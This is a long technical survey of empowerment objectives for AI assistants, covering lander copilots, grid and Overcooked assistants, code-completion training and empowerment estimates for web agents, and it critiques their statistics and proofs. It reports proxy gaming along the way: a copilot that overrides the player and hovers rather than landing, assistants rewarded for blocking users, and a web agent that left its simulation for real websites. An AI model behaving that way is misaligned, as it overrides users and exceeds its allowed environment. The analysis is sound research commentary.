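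The question closest to the method's purpose was whether players had sufficient control over the lander. Their average rating was 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it (corrected p = 0.175). Players also gave the copilot with the bonus a lower score for overriding useful commands, 4.5 against 5.35 (corrected p = 0.371). Both differences are in the direction Du and colleagues hoped for, but with 20 players they are too uncertain to show that a reward for control makes users feel more in control.

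When asked which copilot they preferred, players most often chose 7, the strongest preference for the one with the bonus. But the average was 4.9, not far above the neutral 4. The standard deviation was 2, so some players must have preferred the copilot without the bonus.

Their comments help to explain the mixed ratings. The copilot with the bonus slowed the lander and kept it stable, and most players used the extra time to steer towards the flags, but they had less control over the side thrusters. The ordinary copilot steadied the lander less reliably and sometimes took over. In one recorded game, it swung left while the player was trying to go right. Designers of shared-control systems often hand-write rules for steadying a vehicle, but here the bonus produced this behaviour, because a stable lander can go in more directions than one that is falling fast.

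### The copilot that would not land

As Du and colleagues increased the weight c_emp, the copilot concentrated more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The spacecraft was safe and could have gone almost anywhere, but the player could not land it.

The variance bonus explains this behaviour. A lander high above the surface can end up in many places within the horizon, but near the ground most of the simulated futures end close together, so the variance falls. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked whether the proxy rewards preventing a landing, and the copilot's hovering shows that it can. Rewarding true empowerment can have the same effect, since finishing a task often reduces what someone can do next.

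The bonus has a second weakness in shared autonomy. The player and the copilot control the same lander, and the simulations measure where random thruster commands could take it, not how many of the player's commands the copilot carries out. A copilot can therefore earn the full bonus by keeping the lander highly controllable while ignoring the player. In the grid, by contrast, the user moved independently, and the assistant could affect the user's options only by moving blocks.

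The landing reward limited this tendency at c_emp = 0.001. It also required checking during training whether each landing had succeeded, which is easy in a game with flags. Without the landing reward, a designer would need another way to make the copilot let the user finish.

### Measuring choice directly

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2022) proposed a simpler objective, in which the assistant tries to give another agent, the "leader", more choice. The paper defines choice in three ways, which trade accuracy for ease of calculation.

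Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, H(S_{t+n} | s_t), which also reflects how likely each state is. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It needs no simulation of the environment, but it matches one-step entropic choice only if each action reliably leads to a different state.

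All of these measures are based on the leader's actual behaviour, whereas empowerment is based on the behaviour that would reveal the most control. Entropic choice also leaves out H(S | A), the term in mutual information that accounts for noise. It equals effective empowerment when each action has only one possible outcome, but the two can differ widely when outcomes are random.

If the user in the hall with four doors chooses each door equally often, and the doors work only 90% of the time, empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.37. Entropic choice stays at 2 bits because all four rooms remain equally likely. It would be 2 bits even if every door led to a random room, so an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to repair the doors. Du and colleagues' variance proxy also fails to account for noise.

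Entropic choice uses the leader's actual behaviour, which also carries information about their goals. Suppose the user takes the kitchen door 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. If the doors are reliable, entropic choice is only 0.24 bits. Unlocking a fifth door that this user would hardly ever take adds almost nothing to entropic choice, but it raises discrete choice from four to five if there is any chance of using it. The assistant never estimates a goal, but under entropic choice its reward still depends on what the user tends to do. With a human user, the designer would first have to learn those tendencies from observation.

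Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the objective only on simulated agents. Their simplest environments are small grids with doors and dead ends, where an assistant can help by opening a door or by keeping out of the way. They also used a foraging game, an environment with resources, and a game of tag in which the assistant can protect the leader from pursuers. They report that assistants trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. One possible reason is that choice changes at almost every step, so the assistant gets frequent feedback, whereas a reward for the leader's success may come only at the end.

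They also ran AvE on the grids with doors and dead ends and reported failures. Random sampling is one plausible weakness in such layouts. If the only way out of a room is five steps straight ahead, a simulated user who picks one of four directions at random at each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the exit in five steps. Ten simulations would all miss it about 99% of the time, and even 1,000 would all miss it more than a third of the time. When they all miss, opening the exit would not change the estimate, so the assistant would get no reward for it.

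Rewarding choice can also fail, and Franzmeyer and colleagues report a failure that involves blocking. Immediate choice in particular can reward an assistant for obstructing the user. The user who heads for the kitchen 97% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.24 bits while the door is open. If the assistant blocks the door and the user starts trying all four directions at random, immediate choice rises to 2 bits, although the user can no longer reach the one room they wanted.

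## Learning to estimate empowerment from experience

Random simulations rarely reach an outcome that takes several deliberate steps, such as leaving a room by its only exit. An assistant could instead learn from experience which states tend to follow each of the user's actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues used this idea to build a training method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). The assistant needs no simulator, goal set or model of how the user chooses actions, but it must observe those actions.

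### Effective empowerment

ESR maximises effective empowerment, the influence that the user's actions have on the future when the user behaves as usual. Let Aₜ be the user's action at step t, sₜ the state at that step, and S⁺ the state a random number of steps later. Effective empowerment is the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | sₜ),

summed over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, has two functions. It gives later steps less weight, and it sets how far ahead S⁺ lies. The probability that S⁺ is k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.9 it is ten steps ahead on average.

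Unlike empowerment as originally defined, this measure considers one action at a time and uses the choices the user actually makes, so unlocking a door the user never goes through does not increase it. Myers and colleagues consider this an advantage because the assistant helps the user reach "the desired states, not all states".

Adding up the terms gives the assistant a reason to prepare for later steps. For example, it may need several turns to move a block before the user's next action can have more effect. In grid experiments, an assistant that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than one trained with γ = 0.9.

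### A reward from two predictions

Mutual information is the average of a log ratio,

log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)],

where a_H is the user's action and a_R is the assistant's. The ratio compares how likely the later state was given both actions with how likely it was given only the assistant's. Suppose the user picks each of two doors half the time, and each door leads to its own room with probability 0.75 and to the other room otherwise. When the user ends up in the intended room, the ratio is 0.75/0.5 and its logarithm is 0.58 bits. When they end up in the wrong one, the logarithm is −1 bit. The average is 0.19 bits, which is the mutual information.

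The probabilities themselves are hard to learn when the state is an image of a kitchen, so Myers and colleagues train three neural networks that each turn their input into a vector (a list of 100 numbers in most of their experiments). The first, φ, receives the state and both actions. The second, φ′, receives the state and the assistant's action but not the user's. The third, ψ, receives a later state.

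The networks learn by contrast. The program draws a batch of moments from recorded episodes, together with a later state from each episode. It then adjusts φ and ψ so that the inner product of their vectors is high for a moment and the later state that really followed it, and low for a moment and a later state from elsewhere in the batch. It does the same for φ′ and ψ. When training has converged, the inner products are

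φ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / (C₁ P(s⁺))]

φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / (C₂ P(s⁺))],

where P(s⁺) is how common the later state is overall and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second from the first removes P(s⁺) and leaves the log ratio plus log(C₂/C₁). The assistant's reward is this difference, (φ − φ′) · ψ.

For example, suppose a square of the grid makes up 2% of all later states, 10% of those that follow the present state and assistant's action, and 20% if the user also steps right. Ignoring the constants, the inner products are log₂(20/2) = 3.32 with the user's step and log₂(10/2) = 2.32 without it. The reward is the difference, 1 bit, because the user's step doubled the chance of reaching that square.

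The constants shift every reward by the same amount, and Myers and colleagues point out that this doesn't change which policy is best. That is true if all episodes have the same length, but if an episode ended as soon as the user reached the goal, a positive shift would reward the assistant for delaying the user.

Training repeats three steps. First, the user and the assistant act together for one episode, which the program stores. The program then updates the three networks with stored episodes. Finally, it updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning, with (φ − φ′) · ψ as the reward. None of these steps uses the user's goal or a signal of success. In principle, the second network doesn't need the assistant's action as an input, but including it helped, especially in grids with many blocks. Myers and colleagues suspect that it makes the estimates less noisy.

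### Average and largest influence

Myers and colleagues explain effective empowerment geometrically by equating the mutual information with the largest divergence between the outcomes of one action and the user's usual mix of outcomes. This divergence is D(a) from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. But in general, mutual information is the average of D(a), weighted by how often the user takes each action. The average equals the maximum only when every action the user takes has the maximal divergence, which is the condition for channel capacity.

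In the hall with two doors into one room, if the user picks all four doors equally often, D is 1 bit for each door to the shared room and 2 bits for each of the others. The mutual information is then 1.5 bits, while the largest divergence is 2 bits. If the user instead picks doors with the probabilities that maximize the mutual information, D is 1.58 bits for every door, so the two quantities are equal. The gap is much larger for the user with four separate rooms who goes to the kitchen 97% of the time. A door they take 1% of the time has a divergence of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, while the mutual information is 0.24 bits.

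Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on ESR, state the relationship correctly in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They define effective empowerment as the average divergence and prove that its maximum over all behaviours equals the largest divergence from a central distribution. The earlier equation does not affect ESR's training, since the reward averages over the actions users take, but it does affect the interpretation. Myers and colleagues describe the assistant as enlarging the set of futures the user can reach. This describes empowerment better than effective empowerment, which can stay low however many futures are open.

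### Predictable users

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the user's action:

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s).

If the state fully determines the user's action, H(A | s) and effective empowerment are both zero. For example, if a user always takes the kitchen door from the hall, knowing their action adds nothing to a prediction from the state, so φ and φ′ make the same predictions. The assistant then gets the same reward whether it clears the way to the kitchen, stands still or blocks the door.

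Blocking may even score higher, as with immediate choice. If the user then tries one of the four doors at random and each door's attempt has a different result, one-step effective empowerment rises to 2 bits.

The problem is smaller if the user's goal varies and the state doesn't reveal it. Suppose the user is equally likely to want any of the four rooms and always takes the correct door. The goal determines their action, but the assistant doesn't know the goal, so the action has 2 bits of entropy and the effective empowerment can be 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, analyse this case with a related measure, the information that flows from a user's actions to the whole path of states. They split it into what an observer of the path could learn about the goal and influence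 that the goal does not explain. The second part is zero if the user acts deterministically given any goal.

An assistant can therefore be goal-agnostic, in that it estimates no goal, even though its whole reward is information about the goal. It does better when outcomes show more clearly what the user was trying to do. This information is also limited. If there are four equally likely goals and the state records the history, such a user's actions can carry at most 2 bits in total, because each action counts only for what earlier ones have not revealed. Once the user is visibly walking to the kitchen, their next steps are predictable and add little.

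The part that the goal does not explain includes exploration and mistakes. A joystick user's tremor makes their input less predictable, which raises effective empowerment if each tremor moves the robot arm. An ESR assistant on the same controls would then have a reason to pass the tremor through, although most users would want it filtered out.

### The theorem on average reward

Myers and colleagues also ask when effective empowerment helps a user who has a reward function the assistant does not know. Their theorem is

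√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. J is the user's average total reward over many possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user is noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational), which here means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after it. At β = 0 they act at random, and a higher β makes them more consistent.

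The inequality says that J is at least (e/β)√E. Raising E raises this minimum, but J may be well above it. One assistant could have a minimum of 0.3 and a J of 0.35, while another has a minimum of 0.2 and a J of 0.6. J is also an average over reward functions, so a user with an unusual goal may get less than the minimum. For the same E, the minimum is lower for more rational users because β is in the denominator.

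The result also depends on several assumptions.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. If the state includes a lamp with 256 brightness levels, differences between those levels matter as much as differences between rooms. Few people have such preferences. Myers and colleagues say the argument also works for other distributions if the objective includes a correction for the states that users are more likely to value. That correction would require the designer to supply information about users' goals.

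Myers and colleagues require that some behaviour of the user and the assistant can reach every state from the start. Their proof also needs the user to be able to return to earlier states, because it assumes that the distant future no longer depends on the present state or action. Suppose the four doors lock behind the user, who has a β close to zero and picks one almost at random. The choice determines where they will be from then on, so effective empowerment approaches 2 bits as γ approaches 1. But (β/e)J is close to zero, so the inequality fails.

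If the user can return from any state, a single step has no effect on where they will be in the distant future. In the appendix, the only remaining link between the user's current action and that future is their reward function. Someone who steps towards the kitchen now probably likes the kitchen, and will probably spend time there later. The proof therefore replaces the user's influence on the future with the information their actions carry about their reward. If the reward function is fixed and known, this information is zero. The theorem applies to a mixture of users with different rewards, or to one user whose goals vary, and gives no useful guarantee for a single user with one fixed goal.

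A long horizon also weakens the guarantee for the mixture. Total reward stays between 0 and 1 regardless of the horizon, so a single wrong action reduces it by less as the horizon grows. With β fixed, the user's choices therefore become almost random and carry almost no information about the reward, and the guaranteed minimum approaches zero.

ESR's training does not assume a Boltzmann-rational user, but the theorem does, and its proof has a gap. The proof assumes that the information in an action is at most (β/e × gain)², where the gain is how much more reward the user gets than by acting at random. Suppose one of two actions brings a total reward of 1 and the other brings 0, either is equally likely to be the better one, and β = 1. The user picks the better action 73% of the time, a gain of 0.23. Their action carries 0.11 nats of information about which is better (a nat is 1.44 bits), but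 the assumed limit is only 0.007. For a single action, the information in nats is in fact at most β times the gain, which is 0.23 here. Actions that reveal a noisily rational user's reward are therefore still a sign that the user is doing better than chance, but the square-root formula does not follow from the published proof.

Ji and colleagues prove a different bound for an agent that learns a set of behaviours and, once it sees a reward function, picks the best of them. If the rewards come from a distribution that treats all states alike, the average reward is at least about half the mutual information in nats. They stress that a situation with more empowerment doesn't always have a higher average reward. A starting state that leads reliably to either of two places can have more empowerment but a lower average reward than one that leads less reliably to any of three. If some states matter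 more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the reward from choosing well is close to zero. This can also happen in continuous spaces. A robot hand that could put a cup in any of a thousand distinguishable positions within one millimetre would have nearly 10 bits of empowerment, but few users would care which position it chose.

### Grids with up to ten blocks

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' block-moving task, using the original two blocks and then five, seven or ten. Ten blocks fill two fifths of a five-by-five grid. They compared ESR with four other assistants: AvE; the goal-inferring assistant from the AvE experiments, which needs a model of the environment; one that inferred the user's reward function from behaviour; and one that acted at random.

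With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, but ESR took longer. In the harder grids, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The goal-inferring and reward-inferring assistants also failed on all but the easiest version. Each result is an average over 20 training runs.

Training ESR took about 250,000 steps with two blocks and about 1.5 million with ten. At one step per second, 1.5 million steps would take a person more than 17 days without a break.

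### Three kitchens

The second test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and serve dishes together in a small kitchen. The assistant saw the kitchen as an image and could carry ingredients and dishes. The simulated user was a network that imitated recorded play. The table gives the average reward in each layout, with the margins Myers and colleagues report.

| Assistant | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
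|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |
| Random | 69.26 | 59.36 | 6.02 |
| Reward inference | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 5.96 ± 0.20 |
| AvE | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 5.69 ± 0.93 |

ESR had the highest reward in all three layouts. The random assistant is the most informative comparison, because the other methods seldom beat it. In Cramped Room, the random assistant earned 69, against 39 for reward inference and 5 for AvE. This is probably because an assistant with a poor objective can stand in the way in such a small kitchen, while one that moves at random soon steps aside. ESR's reward there was 18 times AvE's but only 32% above the random assistant's. Its advantage over random was 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in Coordination Ring, where the average covers just five training runs. Comparing ESR only with AvE makes its improvement look much larger.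 The results don't include a partner that knows the task, so they don't show how much of the possible help ESR provided.

In one recorded episode in Coordination Ring, the assistant waits for the user to put an onion in an empty pot, then adds one itself. Another pot is nearly full, and filling it would probably produce a dish sooner. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the user's lead because this increases the effect of the user's actions.

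Both tests used only simulated users, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also note that the assistant has to learn by trial and error with the user present, that a user's actions can be hard to observe outside a game, and that ESR assumes both agents see the same state. An assistant able to restrict its own observations might increase its measured reward without helping. A more general risk is that the user's goal may itself limit their options.

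### Later work

Researchers have since reused the objective more often than the estimator. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) train assistants in new grid worlds to maximise a simulated user's effective empowerment. They define it for several actions in sequence instead of one, and estimate it by sampling many possible continuations of the game. This shows that other researchers can use effective empowerment as a reward, but it does not test ESR's contrastive networks.

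*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates influence from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. It builds predictions about distant states from single recorded steps. A similar method could let an assistant learn from old recordings of a user before helping them. However, the work is about agents that explore on their own behalf, and recordings of a user acting alone would not show how that person responds to an assistant.

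*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to writing with a language model. If the next stretch of text is easy to predict, writing it gives the person little influence over the result, so the assistant learns to write that part for them.

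## Empowerment for language-model assistants

A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot proposes the next lines of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects them and then continues typing. A long proposal saves time if it is right, but it may contain a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and undo. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues introduced Empower, a method that uses effective empowerment to decide where a proposal should stop.

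Language models tend to step in early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models and people monitored a student's reasoning on brain teasers. The models intervened in 94% of cases, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened in 74%, about three quarters of the way through.

### Where a suggestion stops

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The negative logarithm of that probability, in bits, measures how surprising the passage is and equals the sum of its tokens' surprise.

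Empower takes a finished program, picks a random point in it and treats everything before that point as what the user has typed. It then builds a completion from the text that follows, adding one token at a time while the total surprise stays below a threshold η, and trains the assistant to produce this completion and stop. Ellis and colleagues assume that users would accept text they went on to write themselves, so training needs neither test results nor a record of accepted suggestions. The threshold is applied only before training, and in use the assistant relies on what it has learned about when to stop.

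Suppose the user has typed `for i in range(` and the program continues with the tokens below.

| Next token | Probability | Probability of the completion so far | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| `):` | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| `if` | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.20 |
| `a` | 0.60 | 0.13 | 2.93 |
| `[i]` | 0.90 | 0.12 | 3.08 |
| `%` | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.41 |

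Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 in their simulations and to 4 in their study with people. At 0.32 bits, a completion needs a probability of at least 80%, so this one ends at the new line. The assistant finishes the loop's header and the user decides what the loop does. At 4 bits, a probability of about 6% is enough, so the completion also includes `if a[i]`, even though the model gave `if` a probability of only 25%.

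The threshold limits a completion's length as well as its uncertainty. A token with a probability of 99% adds 0.0145 bits, so 23 of them in a row exceed the stricter threshold and end the completion, even if the next token is just as predictable.

### The link to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues consider the user's effective empowerment one token at a time, meaning how much the user's next token reveals about the later text. The token's entropy limits this value, so it is low for predictable tokens. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and save the user's effort for places where it makes more difference.

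One of the argument's approximations is how Empower estimates entropy. Entropy is the average surprise over everything the user might write, but Empower uses only the surprise of what the user did write. If 95% of users would write `return` at some point and 5% would write `raise`, the entropy is 0.29 bits, but the estimate is 0.07 bits for a program with `return` and 4.32 bits for one with `raise`. Such estimates are right on average but can be far off for a single program.

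The probabilities also come from a model that has to stand in for the user. Ellis and colleagues use the untrained version of the assistant, which is given the code but not the problem the code is meant to solve. A line that the problem fully determines can therefore look like an open choice.

A token with low entropy always has low effective empowerment, but a token with high entropy can have low effective empowerment too. In the simulations, however, the user cannot change earlier code, so every later version of the program contains the token, and its effective empowerment equals its entropy. An arbitrary variable name therefore counts as much as the choice of algorithm if both are equally hard to predict.

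Empower does not measure what the user can do after accepting a suggestion. A helper function might make many later programs easier to write, but the method gives the assistant no credit for this benefit. It trains the assistant to write the function only if the function's text is predictable.

### Predictable decisions

Predictable text can still contain a decision. In one problem from the user study, a player moved on a grid whose rows and columns were numbered from 1, but Python counts from 0. A correct program could look up the player's square with `grid[r-1][c-1]`. Suppose the language model gives the more common `grid[r][c]` a probability of 90%. That text adds only 0.15 bits, so an assistant trained at the stricter threshold could learn to write it, and the program would then check the wrong square for lava.

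The model's predictions about typical programs thus act as an implicit prior over goals, so its suggestions fit users with common aims better than users with unusual ones. The summary for general readers that accompanies *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as what the model is confident "every human would write". The model can be confident because nearly every program in its training data makes the same choice, and still be wrong about a particular user. That user can limit the harm by rejecting the suggestion, but only if they notice the mistake.

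Ellis and colleagues' training objective contains no estimate of the user's goal, and they say their approach does not try to infer it. But they instruct the assistant to "infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be", which a language model can do only by guessing the program's purpose from the code so far. A measure of how well the user can attain particular goals, like the one Heitzig and Potham propose, would in principle count the wrong lookup as a loss. It would also need a model of how suggestions affect those goals, and Heitzig and Potham leave training such world models to others.

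### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on the language model Gemma-3-27B's attempts at 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, without filtering out incorrect solutions. Gemma then simulated the user. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion and added at most ten tokens of its own. In a second set of experiments, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training programs and simulated the user.

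The assistants were three smaller models. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with the untrained models, run with and without a ten-token limit, and with versions trained to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of the same programs. The table gives the percentage of 554 LiveCodeBench problems for which the finished program passed every test. Standard errors are between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

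| User | Assistant | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Trained on next 10 tokens | Untrained, 10-token limit | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
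| Llama | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower had the highest pass rate in every row, although its 2-point lead over the ten-token limit for Qwen3-8B with the Llama user is within the margin of error. It also came first on a score that gives less credit for a solved problem the more text the user had to read and write.

The original abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but these pass rates do not support that average. The largest single gain, from 9.7% to 28.2%, is 191%, and the average over the three assistants is between 88% and 117%, depending on the user and the baseline. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, omits the 192% figure. The trained baselines are also weak. With the Llama user, five of the six did worse than the untrained assistant they started from. Empower's gains over the untrained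 assistants range from 19% to 175%.

Shorter suggestions explain part of the acceptance rate but probably not the pass rate. With the Llama user, the ten-token limit raised acceptance of the untrained assistants' suggestions from 30–35% to 54–60%, above Empower's 32–49%, but changed their pass rates by less than two points. Assistants that Ellis and colleagues trained on completions of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens, solved only 11–16% of the problems. Where a completion stops therefore seems to matter, although no baseline has the same mix of lengths as Empower. A closer test would shuffle Empower's chosen lengths among the training examples, which would keep the mix but remove the link to predictability.

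Even that test could not show that the gain comes from leaving decisions to the user. Empower may have helped partly by providing cleaner training data. Its training text omits surprising tokens, some of which were probably mistakes in Gemma's unchecked programs or guesses that nobody could make without seeing the problem. The other trained assistants learned to imitate these mistakes and guesses.

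The simulated user also differed from a person in ways that favour cautious assistants. It was instructed to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, however short, and it could not delete a mistake once it had accepted one. The results do not include a simulated programmer working alone, so they do not show whether any of the assistants was better than no assistant.

### Eighteen human programmers

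In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in an order hidden from both participants and researchers. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower at η = 4. The other was the same model without Empower training, with a limit of 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose this pair because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

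Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.24).

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per user | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
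| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Users accepted Empower's suggestions at a 31% higher rate than the untrained assistant's, but Empower made 38% fewer, so each user accepted about 17 of its suggestions on average, compared with 21 of the untrained assistant's. The p-value for the difference in acceptance rate (0.0002) is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. The suggestions went to only 18 people, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies.

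Users deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower than with the untrained assistant, and 17 of the 18 said they had to delete its text less often. But Empower's suggestions were also 47% shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, users deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the untrained assistant. So the smaller number of deleted characters is not evidence that Empower's text was more accurate per character.

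The study had no baseline with suggestions as short as Empower's. If 20 tokens come to about 82 characters, Empower's suggestions averaged roughly ten tokens, so the untrained model with a ten-token limit would have been a closer comparison. Participants may simply have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions. That would be a benefit, but a designer could provide it without using empowerment. Ellis and colleagues instead attribute the preference to an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more", which is hard to reconcile with a threshold loose enough to admit several real choices. They do not report whether participants passed more tests or finished sooner with either assistant.

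### Measuring a language model's own control

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) evaluate language models that act by themselves, for instance by browsing websites. They measure effective empowerment, which is how much the agent's own actions influence what happens next. An agent could have a great deal of effective empowerment while leaving its user very little control.

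Their method, EELMA, estimates this influence as ESR does, by comparing predictions of later states made with and without the action. The main new difficulty is that text can describe one state in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a method that counts strings would treat them as different states. EELMA first uses a language model to turn the text into vectors, so that similar descriptions are close together. In a text version of a grid world with reworded descriptions, the counting method had an average error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. Across several such games, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

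Song and colleagues then tested whether agents with more control also complete more tasks. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, they compared four models and found rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 in three areas: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Pooling all the WebArena results gave a correlation of only 0.39.

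The exceptions show that a model can score high without performing well. Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly on the Reddit tasks but had a high score because it left the simulation and wandered around real websites in 40% of its attempts. In a customer-service test with pass rates of 3–7%, smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and each produced its own error message, so their actions influenced what they saw next. A user struggling with a broken program could score well for the same reason. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a similar case in which someone randomly reassigns the keys of an assistive interface. The information that passes from the user's commands to the next state stays the same, even though the user no longer knows which key does what.

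EELMA may be more useful for finding important moments in an agent's behaviour. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and had GPT-4o look for them. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (Mutual information cannot be negative, but this estimate of it can.) EELMA thus identified an action that gave the agent much more access, without any input marking logins as important.

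### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Most people use language models that nobody trained for empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. This definition does not depend on how many options a person has, so someone with many options could still be disempowered by a false belief.

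The researchers mostly rated the potential for such effects, since they could not see what people did afterwards. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort a user's view of reality, and it applied to fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one recurring pattern, the chatbot wrote entire romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some later regretted sending them. An assistant trained with Empower might leave more of a personal message for the user to write, because such text is hard to predict, but Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competitive programming problems.

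Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, also warn that feeling more capable may not mean having more real influence. They followed 51 daily chatbot users. One had been promised an investor presentation by a chatbot, which failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much overall. A user's preference for an assistant, including the 78% in the coding study, is therefore weak evidence that the assistant gives them more control.

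## When more options do not help the user

An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants can be rewarded for increasing the user's control over the environment. The argument is that more control helps people with most of the things they might want, so an assistant that maximizes this user's control will help this user.

The claim that more control is worth having is widely accepted. It is a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means, such as staying alive and gathering resources. Klyubin and colleagues had a similar idea when they proposed empowerment as "a rather universal function". But the title of their paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, limits the claim to cases where users don't have to give up anything else that matters to them to get more control.

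An assistant can give a user more options overall and still remove the one the user needs. Suppose it moves a partition so that the user can reach sixty more rooms but loses access to one. This helps with most goals, but it ruins the plans of a user who wanted that one room, and an assistant without a goal estimate cannot tell whether its user is that person. Maximising control is a further problem because a user can keep gaining options without achieving a goal, just as a person who only ever saves money achieves few of the goals it could help with.

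### Goals that close options

Suppose a lander hovers above three pads and the pilot can reach any of them, which gives the pilot log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment. The lander cannot take off again, so empowerment drops to zero once it lands. An assistant scored on total empowerment over time gets 1.58 bits for each step in the air and nothing afterwards. Landing at once scores 1.58 bits, and hovering for ten steps scores 15.8. Discounting later steps doesn't change the ranking. With a discount factor of 0.9, a second step in the air still adds 1.43 bits and later steps also add to the total, so landing never scores higher than waiting, whichever pad the pilot wants. The copilot that Du and colleagues trained with too large a bonus hovered for much the same reason.

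A reward for landing can outweigh the bonus if the designer gives the bonus a small enough weight. If a landing earns 1 point, waiting one step loses 0.1 points at the same discount factor but gains 1.43 times the bonus's weight. The copilot therefore lets the pilot land only if that weight is below 0.07.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and then has far fewer options for where to go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant to stop people from having children. The family loses options as a side effect of its goal, but sometimes losing options is itself the goal, as when someone hands their car keys to a friend before a party. An assistant that returned the keys would increase the person's options but defeat their plan.

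### Control as a target for AI alignment

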